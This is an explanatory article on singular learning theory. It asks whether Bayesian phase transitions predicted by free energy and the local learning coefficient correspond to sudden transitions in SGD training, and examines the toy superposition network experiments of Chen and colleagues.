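# Do the Bayesian phase transitions of singular learning theory carry over to training by stochastic gradient descent?

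## What do singular learning theory and stochastic gradient descent each describe?

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it for more than two decades. Its theorems describe how a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings changes as the number of training examples grows. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the method engineers use to train networks in practice. It starts with one random parameter setting and adjusts it in many small steps, so at any moment there is a single network rather than a distribution.

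Abrupt changes can occur in both Bayesian learning and training by stochastic gradient descent. In Bayesian learning, most of the posterior probability can move from one region of parameter space to another at a fairly definite number of examples. In training by stochastic gradient descent, a network's error can stay nearly constant for a long time and then fall within a short span of steps. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it a central open question whether the geometry behind the Bayesian account also predicts which solutions gradient descent reaches.

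People are interested in this question largely because they want to know what forms inside a network and when. Two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently and give different answers on new inputs. For this reason, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that testing and evaluation alone cannot give assurances of safety. If a sudden change during training marks the formation of new internal structure, researchers could watch for such changes as they happen. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its research agenda *Learning Theory*, asks whether singular learning theory can catalogue the phases of training. However, the precise theory describes Bayesian learning, while the changes researchers want to detect happen in SGD training. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions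 in a Toy Model of Superposition*, observe that the formal status of sudden transitions in SGD training "has remained elusive", while Bayesian phase transitions have an exact mathematical definition.

### Loss, prior and posterior

A network with d adjustable numbers, its parameters, corresponds to a point w in d-dimensional space. The loss L(w) is the average error of the network at that point. Suppose the network at w assigns a probability p(x | w) to each example x. Its loss on that example is −log p(x | w), which is small when the probability is high. The average of this loss over the n examples of a dataset is the training loss, and its average over the true distribution of data is the population loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that mean squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common losses in deep learning, both have this form.

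Bayesian inference starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density that says which parameters are plausible before any data arrive. After n independent examples, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at w by the probability that w gives to all of them together. That probability is a product of n factors, and since each factor is the exponential of minus a loss, the product equals exp(−nL(w)), with L the training loss. Hence the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data:

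posterior density at w ∝ exp(−nL(w)) · φ(w)

The sample size n therefore multiplies the loss. Suppose two parameter settings have equal prior density and their training losses differ by 0.01. With 100 examples, the better setting has about 2.7 times the other's posterior density. With 1,000 examples, the factor is about 22,000 if the difference in loss stays the same. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) allows a further multiplier in the exponent, the inverse temperature β. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and letting β go to infinity leaves only the best-fitting parameters. Other values give a tempered posterior.

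A region's share of the posterior depends on its volume as well as on the density at each point, so a large region of slightly worse parameters can outweigh a small region of better ones. The free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the region's total unnormalised weight, combines both effects in one number. Singular learning theory is largely a theory of how to measure that volume.

### The SGD update

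SGD has no prior and no distribution. At step t it draws a small random batch of B examples, computes how the loss on each would change with the parameters, and moves downhill:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (average over the batch of ∇ℓᵢ(w(t)))

In this formula ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, ∇ℓᵢ is its gradient, B is the batch size and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The average step over all possible batches is a step down the gradient of the full training loss. Any particular batch gives a somewhat different direction, and that difference is the noise in "stochastic". It comes from the choice of examples rather than being added deliberately.

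The size and shape of the noise in stochastic gradient descent depend on how much the gradients of individual examples differ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), like much of the literature, describes the noise through the covariance of these gradients at w. Larger batches average out more of the differences, and a batch containing the whole dataset has no noise. The noise also varies with w and across directions. It is zero wherever every example's gradient is zero, whatever the batch size.

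### Singular models

The smallest useful example has two parameters, a and b, and computes the function f(x) = abx. Only the product ab affects the output, so (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−2, −3) all give the function 6x. Let the correct answer be 0 for every x, let the loss on an example be half the squared error, and scale the inputs so that x² averages 1. Then the average loss is L = a²b²/2, which is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0. These lines cross at the origin.

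Classical statistics assumes that models are regular. Lau and colleagues call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move, is positive definite everywhere. Every other model is singular. The function abx fails both conditions. At (0.5, 0), changing a has no effect. At the origin, changing a or b alone leaves the function the same, but changing both at once alters it. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with a mathematician who works on the theory, Filan gives this as the reason the set of solutions is not a smooth surface. The shape of this set depends on the target as well as the model. If the correct answer were 6x, the solutions would form the curve ab = 6, which has two branches and no crossing.

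Large networks contain the same arrangement many times. If the weights leading out of a unit are all zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without affecting the output, just as a is free when b = 0. In networks built from rectified linear units, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, lists mixture models, matrix factorisations and Boltzmann machines alongside neural networks, and concludes that almost all models that extract hidden structure are singular.

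In a regular model, the Bayesian posterior approaches a Gaussian around the single best parameter and narrows steadily as the number of samples n grows, with a width proportional to 1/√n. In a singular model, there may be no single best parameter, and the posterior probability is divided among regions of different shape.

### The local learning coefficient

To compare such regions one needs a number for how much room each contains. Take a local minimum w* of the population loss, draw a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of those parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, the volume follows the law

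V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), the whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When λ is lower, the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the minimum is more degenerate. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC in terms of information. When m = 1, specifying the parameters takes about λ more bits each time an already small tolerance is halved.

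For a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, L = w₁² + … + w_d², the region where L < ε is a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Stretching the bowl changes c but not the exponent. Every regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, which is why counting parameters was enough for classical statistics.

Like x², the quartic L = x⁴ has one parameter and one minimum, but it is flatter near the minimum. The condition x⁴ < ε means |x| < ε^(1/4), an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, half the value for x². At a tolerance of 0.0001, the interval for x² has length 0.02 and the one for x⁴ has length 0.2. So a minimum can be degenerate even when it is a single point. When the minima do form a line or plane, and the loss is a sum of squares in the other directions, the LLC is half the number of squares. In the interview with Filan, Murfet gives the example of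 a loss with ten parameters and eight squares, which has an LLC of 4 instead of the 5 it would have with ten squares.

The crossing lines of abx illustrate the multiplicity m. Near a point on one line, away from the origin, the low-loss parameters form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Around the crossing, the region a²b² < ε inside the square where a and b run from −1 to 1 has area 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent is still 1/2, but the logarithmic factor means that m = 2. As ε shrinks, the low-loss volume around the crossing grows relative to that of an equally sized patch elsewhere on the lines.

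For most losses, λ and m are hard to find by inspection. The general method is to change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on, while the volume element times the prior gains factors |u₁|^(h₁), |u₂|^(h₂) and so on. Hironaka proved a theorem that guarantees such coordinates exist when the loss is analytic. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum at the same point. For x⁴, k = 2 and h = 0, so λ = 1/4. For a²b², both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

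Two conditions in the definition matter when applying it to training. It uses the population loss, which SGD on a finite dataset never computes, and it requires a local minimum. At a saddle, the gradient is zero but some nearby parameters have lower loss, so the volume does not shrink to zero. Levine lists finding the right replacement for the definition at saddles as an open problem, which matters because plateaus in training often occur near them.

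### Sample size and training time

The term "learning process" means different things in singular learning theory and in SGD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) defines the Bayesian learning process as the change in the posterior as n increases, where n counts examples, not time steps. The posteriors for 1,000 and 2,000 examples are two distributions, each determined by its data and the prior, regardless of the order in which the examples arrived. SGD traces a path indexed by the number of steps, and the path depends on the starting point, the order of the examples, the learning rate and the batch size. An engineer can run SGD for a million steps on the same 1,000 examples without changing the posterior.

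For the function abx, with the target still at 0 and a uniform prior on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−na²b²/2). The box around the crossing at a = b = 0 in which both parameters lie between −0.1 and 0.1 takes up 1% of the square. It holds about 3% of the posterior at n = 100, 14% at n = 10,000 and 39% at n = 1,000,000. As the sample grows, the posterior slowly concentrates around the crossing, which is the most degenerate point.

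If we train the same model by SGD from a = 0.8, b = 0.3, each step reduces a by an amount proportional to ab² and b by an amount proportional to a²b. For a small learning rate, these steps keep a² − b² almost constant, so the path bends down to the horizontal axis and ends near (0.74, 0), well outside the box. Random batches scale both changes by the same factor, so they affect the speed along the path but not its shape. On the axis every example's gradient is zero, so there is no noise and training stops. More steps or more data would not bring the parameters to the crossing. This example favours the sceptical view because its labels contain no errors. With noisy labels, the gradients would still differ between examples on the axis, and the parameters would keep moving.

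No general theorem connects the Bayesian theory to SGD training. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) sees little reason in advance to expect local search methods such as SGD to favour singular solutions, but notes growing experimental evidence that they do. He adds that the Bayesian theory concerns the population loss at large sample sizes, whereas training uses the loss on a fixed sample, and that a rigorous connection is still missing. Murfet told Filan that expecting the stages of Bayesian learning to reappear in SGD training was not yet "a theoretically justified step" and that this was only a prediction to test.

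Some theorists replace SGD with Langevin training, which is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, and study the distribution it eventually reaches. In that setting, the posterior describes only the end of training. *Lecture notes* (2026), on Gaussian processes and feature learning, therefore warns that studying only stationary states cannot capture curriculum learning or other effects that depend on the course of training.

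Researchers who measure trained networks mostly avoid the problem. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a separate small Bayesian model, with a Gaussian prior centred on that point to keep the sampling nearby. This lets researchers use Bayesian quantities at any checkpoint, but it does not explain why or when SGD would move from one neighbourhood to another.

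## What is a Bayesian phase transition, and what sets its sample size?

A phase is a region of parameter space, usually around one critical point (a setting where the gradient of the loss is zero), whose share of the posterior we track as the number of examples n grows. A Bayesian phase transition is a sample size at which one phase overtakes another in its share of the posterior.

Predicting the sample size requires the losses of the two phases, their local learning coefficients, and some constants about which the theory provides much less information.

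### The free energy formula

The free energy of a region W, with L the training loss and φ the prior, is

F(W) = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over W.

A region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its free energy, so a region whose free energy is 5 lower than another's holds about 148 times as much of the posterior.

For large n, Watanabe proved that

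F = nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where w* is the best parameter in the region, λ and m are its learning coefficient and multiplicity, and O(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. As Levine states the theorem, it requires an analytic loss and a mild condition on variance: near the best parameters, the log-likelihood ratio between truth and model must not vary much more than its mean allows.

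The volume law from the previous section explains the logarithms. After n examples, a parameter whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n has almost no weight. The remaining parameters fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of that volume gives the two middle terms. For a regular model with d parameters, they reduce to the (d/2) log n penalty in the Bayesian information criterion.

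Between a thousand and a million examples, nL grows a thousandfold while log n only doubles. A phase with high loss and a low λ can therefore hold most of the posterior when data are scarce and almost none of it when n is large.

### The crossing condition

Chen and colleagues cover the parameter space with a finite number of regions, each with its own best parameter in its interior, and apply the formula to every region separately. They fold the log log term, the prior volume of the region and the remainder into one number c, which they treat as constant. For a phase α this gives

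F_α ≈ nL_α + λ_α log n + c_α.

The free energy of the whole model is then close to the lowest free energy among the phases, since the other phases contribute exponentially less. Chen and colleagues call this internal model selection. Statisticians have long used free energy to choose between separate models, and here the same comparison applies to regions inside one model.

Let β be a phase with lower loss than α. Write ΔL = L_α − L_β for the loss it saves, Δλ = λ_β − λ_α for the complexity it adds, and Δc = c_β − c_α. The two free energies are equal when

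nΔL = Δλ log n + Δc.

Suppose that β's loss per example is 0.01 lower and its learning coefficient is 2 higher. With equal constants, the phases' free energies cross near n = 1,457. The table shows what happens when the other quantities change.

| Loss saved, ΔL | Added λ | Δc | Crossing near n = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0 | 1,457 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 3 | 1,799 |
| 0.01 | 2 | −3 | 1,101 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 0 | 3,232 |

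A constant of 3 moves the crossing by almost a quarter because Δλ log n, though it grows with n, is only about 15 at these sample sizes. Chen and colleagues attribute the main constant to the prior. A standard Gaussian prior penalizes each phase by half the squared length of its parameter vector, so phases that need large weights are penalized more. For one transition in their small network, including this term moves the calculated crossing from n = 327 to n = 380.

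The crossing is also more gradual than "jump" suggests. In the first row of the table, phase β holds about 2% of the posterior at n = 1,000 (counting only these two phases) and 99% at n = 2,000. If the added λ were 200 instead of 2, the crossing would move to about n = 248,000, but the change from 1% to 99% would still take only about a thousand examples. Transitions are therefore sharp relative to n when the phases differ a lot in complexity.

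The sample size at which the transition occurs also varies between datasets. The formula contains the training loss, which depends on the sample, but the table uses a fixed difference in loss. If β reproduces the true distribution and α is close to it, a loss gap of 0.01 implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 in the loss difference on a single example. Over 1,457 examples, the standard deviation of the total difference is about 5.4 units of free energy, more than the constant of 3 in the table. One dataset may therefore reach the transition several hundred examples earlier or later than another, so experimenters need to average over several datasets.

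With more than two phases, a transition can involve very little of the posterior. Chen and colleagues call a transition local when any two phases swap rank, and global when the phase with the most mass changes. Suppose α has loss 0.10 and λ = 2, β has loss 0.09 and λ = 4, and γ has loss 0.05 and λ = 5, with equal constants. Then γ overtakes α near n = 352 and leads from there on. Phases α and β still swap near n = 1,457, but by then each holds only about e^(−51) of the posterior. For β to lead at some stage, the step from α to β would have to reduce the loss by more per unit of added λ than the step from β to γ. Chen and colleagues derive the general rule that, along any sequence of global transitions with equal constants, each step reduces the loss by less per unit of added λ than the step before it.

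### Lower loss or lower complexity

If a new phase has lower loss but becomes preferred only as n grows, it must have a higher λ or a higher constant, and usually it has a higher λ. If its loss, λ and constant were all lower, it would have been preferred from the start and there would be no transition. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, a 2025 paper that applies the same local free energies to the influence of training examples, calls a transition to lower loss and higher λ a "Type-A" transition.

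A drop in both loss and λ makes a Bayesian transition less likely but does not rule it out, because the constants can also differ. If β has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ lower by 1, but a constant higher by 10, it overtakes α near n = 401.

When the losses are equal, the nL terms cancel and the phase with the lower λ holds more of the posterior at large n. It takes the lead at a sample size of exp(Δc/|Δλ|), which is extremely sensitive to the constants. If its λ is lower by 0.5 and its constant is higher by 3, it takes the lead near n = 403. Doubling the difference in constants to 6 squares that number, to about 163,000. The change is also slow, since the ratio of the two masses grows only as n to the power |Δλ|. In the first example, the new phase needs about four million examples to reach 99% of the combined mass. If λ is equal as well, only the multiplicity separates the phases and the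 ratio grows with powers of log n. This is why the crossing point of the model abx gained its share of the posterior so slowly.

The rule that the phase with lower λ prevails at equal loss is safe when the phases give the same distribution over outputs with different parameters. Equal population loss is not enough, because two phases that compute different functions can have the same average loss over the true distribution and still differ on any given sample by an amount of order 1/√n. Multiplied by n, this difference is of order √n and outweighs every logarithm in the formula. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) treats this case and finds a term in the free energy that the usual expansion lacks.

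### First-order and second-order transitions

All the examples so far are first-order transitions, in which two separate phases exist on both sides of the crossing. A loss with one parameter and two wells can produce such a transition. Let the loss be 0.01 + (w + 1)⁴ near w = −1 and (w − 1)² near w = 1, with a high barrier between them and the same prior density in both wells. The left well has λ = 1/4 and the right well has λ = 1/2. Integrating over each well puts the crossing near n = 122, and the formula without constants gives 120. As n passes this value, the posterior average of w moves from the left well towards the right one. The wells do not change with n, so gradient descent with small steps, started in the left well, stays there whether n is 100 or a million.

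*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a Bayesian theory of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in its input. One state of the model copies earlier input weakly and another copies it strongly. At a critical sample size, the most probable copying strength jumps from the weak value to the strong one, although the weak state can remain locally stable up to that point. A measure of gradual progress within the weak state would give little warning of the jump.

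In a second-order transition, the best parameter changes continuously and there is no separate phase to jump to. An example is the loss (w² − s)², where s is a hyperparameter, which the learner does not adjust. For positive s there are two minima, at √s and −√s, each with λ = 1/2. As s falls they approach each other, and at s = 0 they merge at zero, where the loss is w⁴ and λ = 1/4. For negative s there is a single ordinary minimum at zero. Although the minima move continuously, their rate of change with s becomes infinite as s falls to 0.

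That example varies a property of the problem instead of the sample size, and one can study first-order transitions the same way. One can hold n fixed and vary the prior, the true distribution or the inverse temperature, which sets how much weight the posterior gives the data. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) varies the inverse temperature in mixture models, in regression with a matrix of limited rank, and in neural networks with redundant hidden units. In all of them, the posterior concentrates on regions with fewer effective degrees of freedom as the inverse temperature rises, and it fluctuates strongly between competing configurations near the transitions. Sample size and inverse temperature enter the posterior as a product, so raising either has a similar effect, but new examples also change the training loss, while a higher inverse temperature only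 gives more weight to the existing ones.

Some models have no such transitions in n. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) compares a network whose hidden units are fixed at random values with one that learns them. With fixed hidden units the model is regular, and Watanabe expects no abrupt change in where the posterior concentrates. When the network also learns its hidden units, the posterior concentrates near singularities, and the singularities that hold most of its mass may change abruptly as n grows. He offers this as discussion and does not prove that any particular network has a transition.

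### The finite-sample objection

The formula holds as n goes to infinity with the network held fixed, but a phase transition happens at a finite n. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that theory alone may not settle whether the formula is valid in a given range. The theorist Dmitry Vaintrob goes much further in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts the theorem but argues that real networks have far too many parameters to be near the regime it describes. In the worst case, he argues, the data needed to guarantee the prediction grow exponentially with some power of the parameter count.

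In high dimensions, small differences in steepness can add up to a large difference in the constants. Making a valley of the loss 10% steeper in one direction raises its free energy by about 0.05 and leaves its λ unchanged. Making it 10% steeper in a thousand directions raises its free energy by about 48. Adding 48 to the first row of the table moves the crossing from 1,457 to about 6,500, with no change in the loss or λ.

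Vaintrob also objects that exact singularities are fragile. The loss x⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding 0.0001x² raises λ to 1/2, because the quadratic term is larger very close to zero. It is larger only where the loss is below about 0.00000001, so a posterior with far fewer than a hundred million examples would still look as if λ were 1/4. In a real network, small mismatches between architecture and data can add terms like this one. His example is the factorisation of a weight matrix into two smaller matrices. The theory gives a distinctive prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks the values tend to decline gradually, without a clear cutoff, and Vaintrob reports that the singular prediction is then wrong even about how fast the free energy grows.

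*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* analyzes a cleaner case, in which a network with one input, 128 hidden tanh units and 256 parameters has to learn to output zero. The network's output splits into components of increasing complexity whose typical sizes shrink very fast, and a component too small to matter at a given n doesn't constrain the parameters. The effective λ therefore starts low and rises with n. In a sampling experiment, it grew roughly as the square of log n, whereas the formula treats it as constant. *Learning zero* puts the limiting value of λ at 64 and the sample size needed to observe it beyond anything physically possible.

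The value of 64 was wrong. Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on singular learning theory, and Watanabe, by email, both objected that the true value is much lower. An exact formula for networks of this form, quoted in Watanabe's 2026 paper, gives about 5.65. Vaintrob accepted the correction in the comments on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* but maintained that the basic problem remains. By his own quadratic law, the lower limit would need a sample size with about 30% as many digits, for example 24 instead of 80, which still leaves the limit out of reach. Gerraty also pointed out that λ does not depend on the width in two-layer linear networks and in some networks of rectified linear units, so the data required need not grow exponentially with the width. Vaintrob agreed about the linear case.

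The best reply to Vaintrob is that a Bayesian phase transition does not depend on the asymptotic formula. The free energy of a region is an exact integral at every n, and these integrals determine whether two regions swap rank. The asymptotic expansion is one way to predict when they do. If it fails, one can replace λ log n with −log V(1/n), where V(1/n) is the region's actual volume at that scale. Vaintrob himself says that free energy and finite-scale estimates of λ remain sound whether or not a singularity produced them. His objection therefore counts against calculating a critical sample size from the limiting λ of a large network, but leaves open whether the network has transitions.

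That has to be checked by sampling. In the small network of Chen and colleagues, the main transition appeared between 600 and 700 examples, and the formula gives 601. But that network has 18 parameters, and Vaintrob exempts models of about 20 parameters from his criticism. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) reports a search in other neural networks for two coexisting phases with different losses, which would show up as two peaks separated by a valley in the posterior distribution of the total training loss. It found no evidence of them on the architectures and tasks tested. The method blurs differences of less than a few units of total loss, so it could have missed phases that fit the data almost equally well, but a transition like the one in the table's first row would involve a gap of about 15 units.

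## What happened when both kinds of transition were measured in the same small network?

Chen and colleagues looked for Bayesian phase transitions and for sudden transitions in SGD training in the same 18-parameter network. The network was small enough that they could write the population loss as an exact formula, list many of its critical points, and sample the posterior directly. They found both kinds of transition among the same family of critical points, but the clearest transition in the posterior never appeared in training. They proposed a relationship between the two kinds of transition, which they called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

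### The network and its polygons

The network is a version of the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. It takes in six numbers, compresses them to two, and tries to reconstruct all six:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In Chen and colleagues' version, each input has one nonzero entry in a random position, with a random value μ between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

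Each feature has a column of W, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. When one feature is active with size μ, the output for any other feature is ReLU(μ × the dot product of their arrows + bias). If the arrows are at least 90 degrees apart and the bias is zero, that output is zero, as it should be. Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with zero biases, therefore reconstruct four features perfectly. A fifth arrow has to come within 90 degrees of another, so some of one feature's activity leaks into the other's output. A negative bias can block the leak when μ is small, but with some loss of accuracy.

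The critical points are polygons whose corners are the tips of the arrows. In the 5-gon, five arrows of length 1.17 point 72 degrees apart, and their biases are −0.28. The network ignores the sixth feature. Leaks occur only when μ is above about 0.67. In the 6-gon, all six features have arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62.

Squares come in more varieties because a corner can be "dead", meaning its bias is so negative that its output is always zero. Each ignored feature adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss. An ignored feature can also have a bias of 1/12 instead of a negative bias. The network then always outputs 1/12 for that feature, which lowers the loss by about 0.007 compared with always outputting zero. Chen and colleagues mark this with a plus sign, as in "5⁺-gon". They list 18 families of critical points and do not claim that the list is complete. The table shows the 5⁺-gon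 and the families without positive biases.

| Critical point | Features reconstructed | Loss L | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, four dead corners | 0 | 0.333 | 0.0 (estimate) |
| Square, three dead corners | 1 | 0.278 | 1.0 (estimate) |
| Square, two dead corners | 2 | 0.222 | 1.7 (estimate) |
| Square, one dead corner | 3 | 0.167 | 3.0 (estimate) |
| Square, no dead corners | 4 | 0.111 | 5.3 (estimate) |
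| 5-gon | 5 | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 5 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 6 | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The exact value of λ here is half the number of independent directions in which moving the parameters raises the loss. At the 6-gon, turning all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, while the other 17 directions raise it, so λ = 17/2. At the 5-gon, the unused arrow (two numbers) and its bias can also move a little without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions that raise it, so λ = 7.

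This count does not work for the squares. Their arrows are exactly 90 degrees apart, the angle at which leaking begins, so the curvature of the loss depends on the direction of movement. For the simplest case, a square in a network with four features, Chen and colleagues obtain four values of λ between 4 and 5.5, depending on the direction of approach. For squares in the six-feature network, they have only numerical estimates. The free energy formula assumes an analytic loss, so it does not strictly cover the squares, where nearly all the observed SGD transitions start.

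### The transition in the posterior

To measure the posterior, Chen and colleagues drew ten datasets at each sample size. They used a standard Gaussian prior and the No-U-Turn sampler, a Markov chain method that uses gradients to make long moves through parameter space. For each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points and kept 3,000 samples. They sorted the samples into phases by counting the corners of the polygon and the positive biases.

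Between 600 and 700 examples, the 6-gon replaced the 5-gon as the phase with the most posterior samples. Chen and colleagues checked the sorting of samples into phases by grouping similar samples and inspecting members of each group. Above 400 examples, the samples lay close to the known critical points. With fewer examples, the posterior is more spread out, other squares start to matter, and the sorting becomes unreliable.

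The experiment was repeated with fewer features. With five, the posterior moved from the square to the 5-gon. With four, the square has zero loss, and it held most of the posterior at every sample size, as the theory requires.

At 4,000 examples, most of the sampler's chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, although the free energy formula gives that phase a negligible share of the posterior. The sampled proportions therefore depended mainly on where the chains had started. But at the sample sizes in the main experiment, chains moved freely between phases and agreed with one another. The 5-gon to 6-gon transition is therefore good evidence, independent of the formula, that Bayesian phase transitions occur in a neural network at moderate sample sizes.

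### How good is the predicted sample size?

The formula does less well than the published comparison suggests. Chen and colleagues use the crossing condition from the previous section to predict a crossing at n = 601. The 6-gon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises λ by 1.5, and the prior's penalty on its larger weights gives Δc = 2.75. Without Δc, the predicted crossing would be near n = 445.

The calculation also leaves out a factor of one half. The paper defines the probability of an example as proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so the log loss is half the squared error. The losses in the paper's table are full squared errors, and the calculation uses them without halving them. The table below shows the crossing with and without this factor.

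| Loss saved per example | Crossing with Δc = 0 | Crossing with Δc = 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02055 (as in the paper) | 445 | 601 |
| 0.01028 (with the half) | 1,010 | 1,317 |

According to the paper, the sampler used the probability that includes the half. If so, the matching prediction is about 1,320, roughly twice the observed value. If the sampler's code left out the half, 601 is the right comparison.

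Even then, the constant leaves out how steep the valley around each polygon is and how many equivalent copies of the polygon exist, since the features can swap places. Chen and colleagues include only the prior and acknowledge that the constants are not well understood. A crossing at 650 would need a total Δc of about 3.6 with the paper's losses, or about −3.0 with the factor of one half included. Without an independent calculation of Δc, we cannot tell from the experiment which is right, and two omissions may have cancelled out.

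So the close match between 601 and the observed range is weak evidence that the formula can calculate critical sample sizes. The formula does identify the right pair of phases and the right order, and it puts the crossing at roughly the right scale, at hundreds of examples or slightly more than a thousand.

### The transitions in SGD training

For the first set of training runs, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 training examples, batches of 20, and a learning rate of 0.005. Each run lasted 4,500 passes through the data, or 225,000 steps, and started from a square with a little random noise. Only about a quarter of the 30 random seeds produced a transition. In those runs the loss stayed almost flat for a long time, dropped quickly, and then flattened again at the level of another critical point.

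The second set had 400 runs, which started from samples of the posterior at n = 100 and trained for 5,000 passes each, again on 1,000 examples. These runs also spent most of their time at losses that match the listed critical points.

Chen and colleagues summarize the transitions they saw as four sequences:

- a square with three dead corners, then two, then one
- a square with three dead corners, then two
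- a square with two dead corners, then one, then none
- a square with one dead corner, then none, then the 5-gon, then the 5⁺-gon

At every step except the last in the fourth sequence, the network learns to reconstruct one more feature. The loss falls and the estimated λ rises each time. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases".

Chen and colleagues started the first set of runs at squares because this made transitions easier to observe, so those runs provide little evidence of how often transitions follow an ordinary random start. The second set started where the posterior for a small sample is already concentrated. Those runs were therefore expected to begin near Bayesian phases, and only their later movements are informative.

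We should also expect SGD to slow down near the critical points that organise the posterior, because any method that follows the gradient slows down where the gradient is close to zero. Accounts of training that involve no posterior predict plateaus there too. Chen and colleagues make the same point and add that the transitions in SGD and in the posterior need not be related. Shared plateaus are therefore not evidence that SGD follows the posterior from one phase to the next.

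### Negative learning coefficients

The rising λ in these runs is an estimate, and some of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. To estimate λ at a checkpoint w, Chen and colleagues ran 500 steps of Langevin dynamics from w, with a pull back towards it. They then compared the average loss along the way with the loss at w:

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at w)

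The estimate is positive around a minimum because the nearby loss is higher. At the more degenerate squares, the sampler sometimes moved to a different phase with lower loss, which made the estimate negative. Smaller sampling steps reduce this problem, but Chen and colleagues used one setting for every checkpoint because they could not know in advance which critical points a run would visit.

They re-estimated λ more carefully for the list of critical points. They adjusted the step size by hand for each group of similar points, over a hundredfold range, and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point. Where exact values exist, these estimates are 6% to 17% too high: 7.7 for the 5-gon, 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon, and 9.0 for the 6-gon. They are accurate enough to distinguish a square from a 5-gon, but not to compare the 5⁺-gon with the 6-gon, whose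 true values are equal.

Discarding the chains that escape makes the estimates of λ positive, but it may hide saddles among these critical points, and λ has no agreed definition at a saddle. A saddle's downhill directions would also explain why SGD leaves it.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The hypothesis is that every dynamical transition from a phase α to a phase β in neural network training has a Bayesian antecedent, meaning a sample size at which the posterior probability of β overtakes that of α.

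The switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is the clearest transition in the posterior, but Chen and colleagues never saw it in training. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which allows the posterior to have transitions that SGD misses, for example because a high barrier separates the two regions. So nobody can use the hypothesis to predict from the posterior that a given transition will happen in training.

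The hypothesis also can't be used to predict when SGD will make a transition. All of these runs used a fixed dataset of 1,000 examples, so the posterior was fixed too. Chen and colleagues calculate that the antecedent of the step from the square to the 5-gon lies near n = 380. At 1,000 examples the posterior is well past that transition, but SGD still has to make the step, and neither the critical sample size nor the hypothesis determines how long that takes.

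The step from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon fits the Bayesian account less well. The 5⁺-gon has a slightly lower loss, but its λ is higher by 1.5. With the paper's losses, the formula predicts that the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon in posterior probability only near n = 1,600. At n = 1,000 the 5-gon should still be about 30 times as probable, and the posterior samples at that size do contain more 5-gons than 5⁺-gons. Yet SGD training on 1,000 examples moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which lowered the loss but led to a phase that is less probable under the posterior for the same amount of data.

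This case is consistent with the hypothesis because the hypothesis allows an antecedent at any sample size. But the antecedent here involves very little of the posterior. By n = 1,600, the 6-gon has nearly all of the posterior probability, and the two phases that swap places have about five billionths each.
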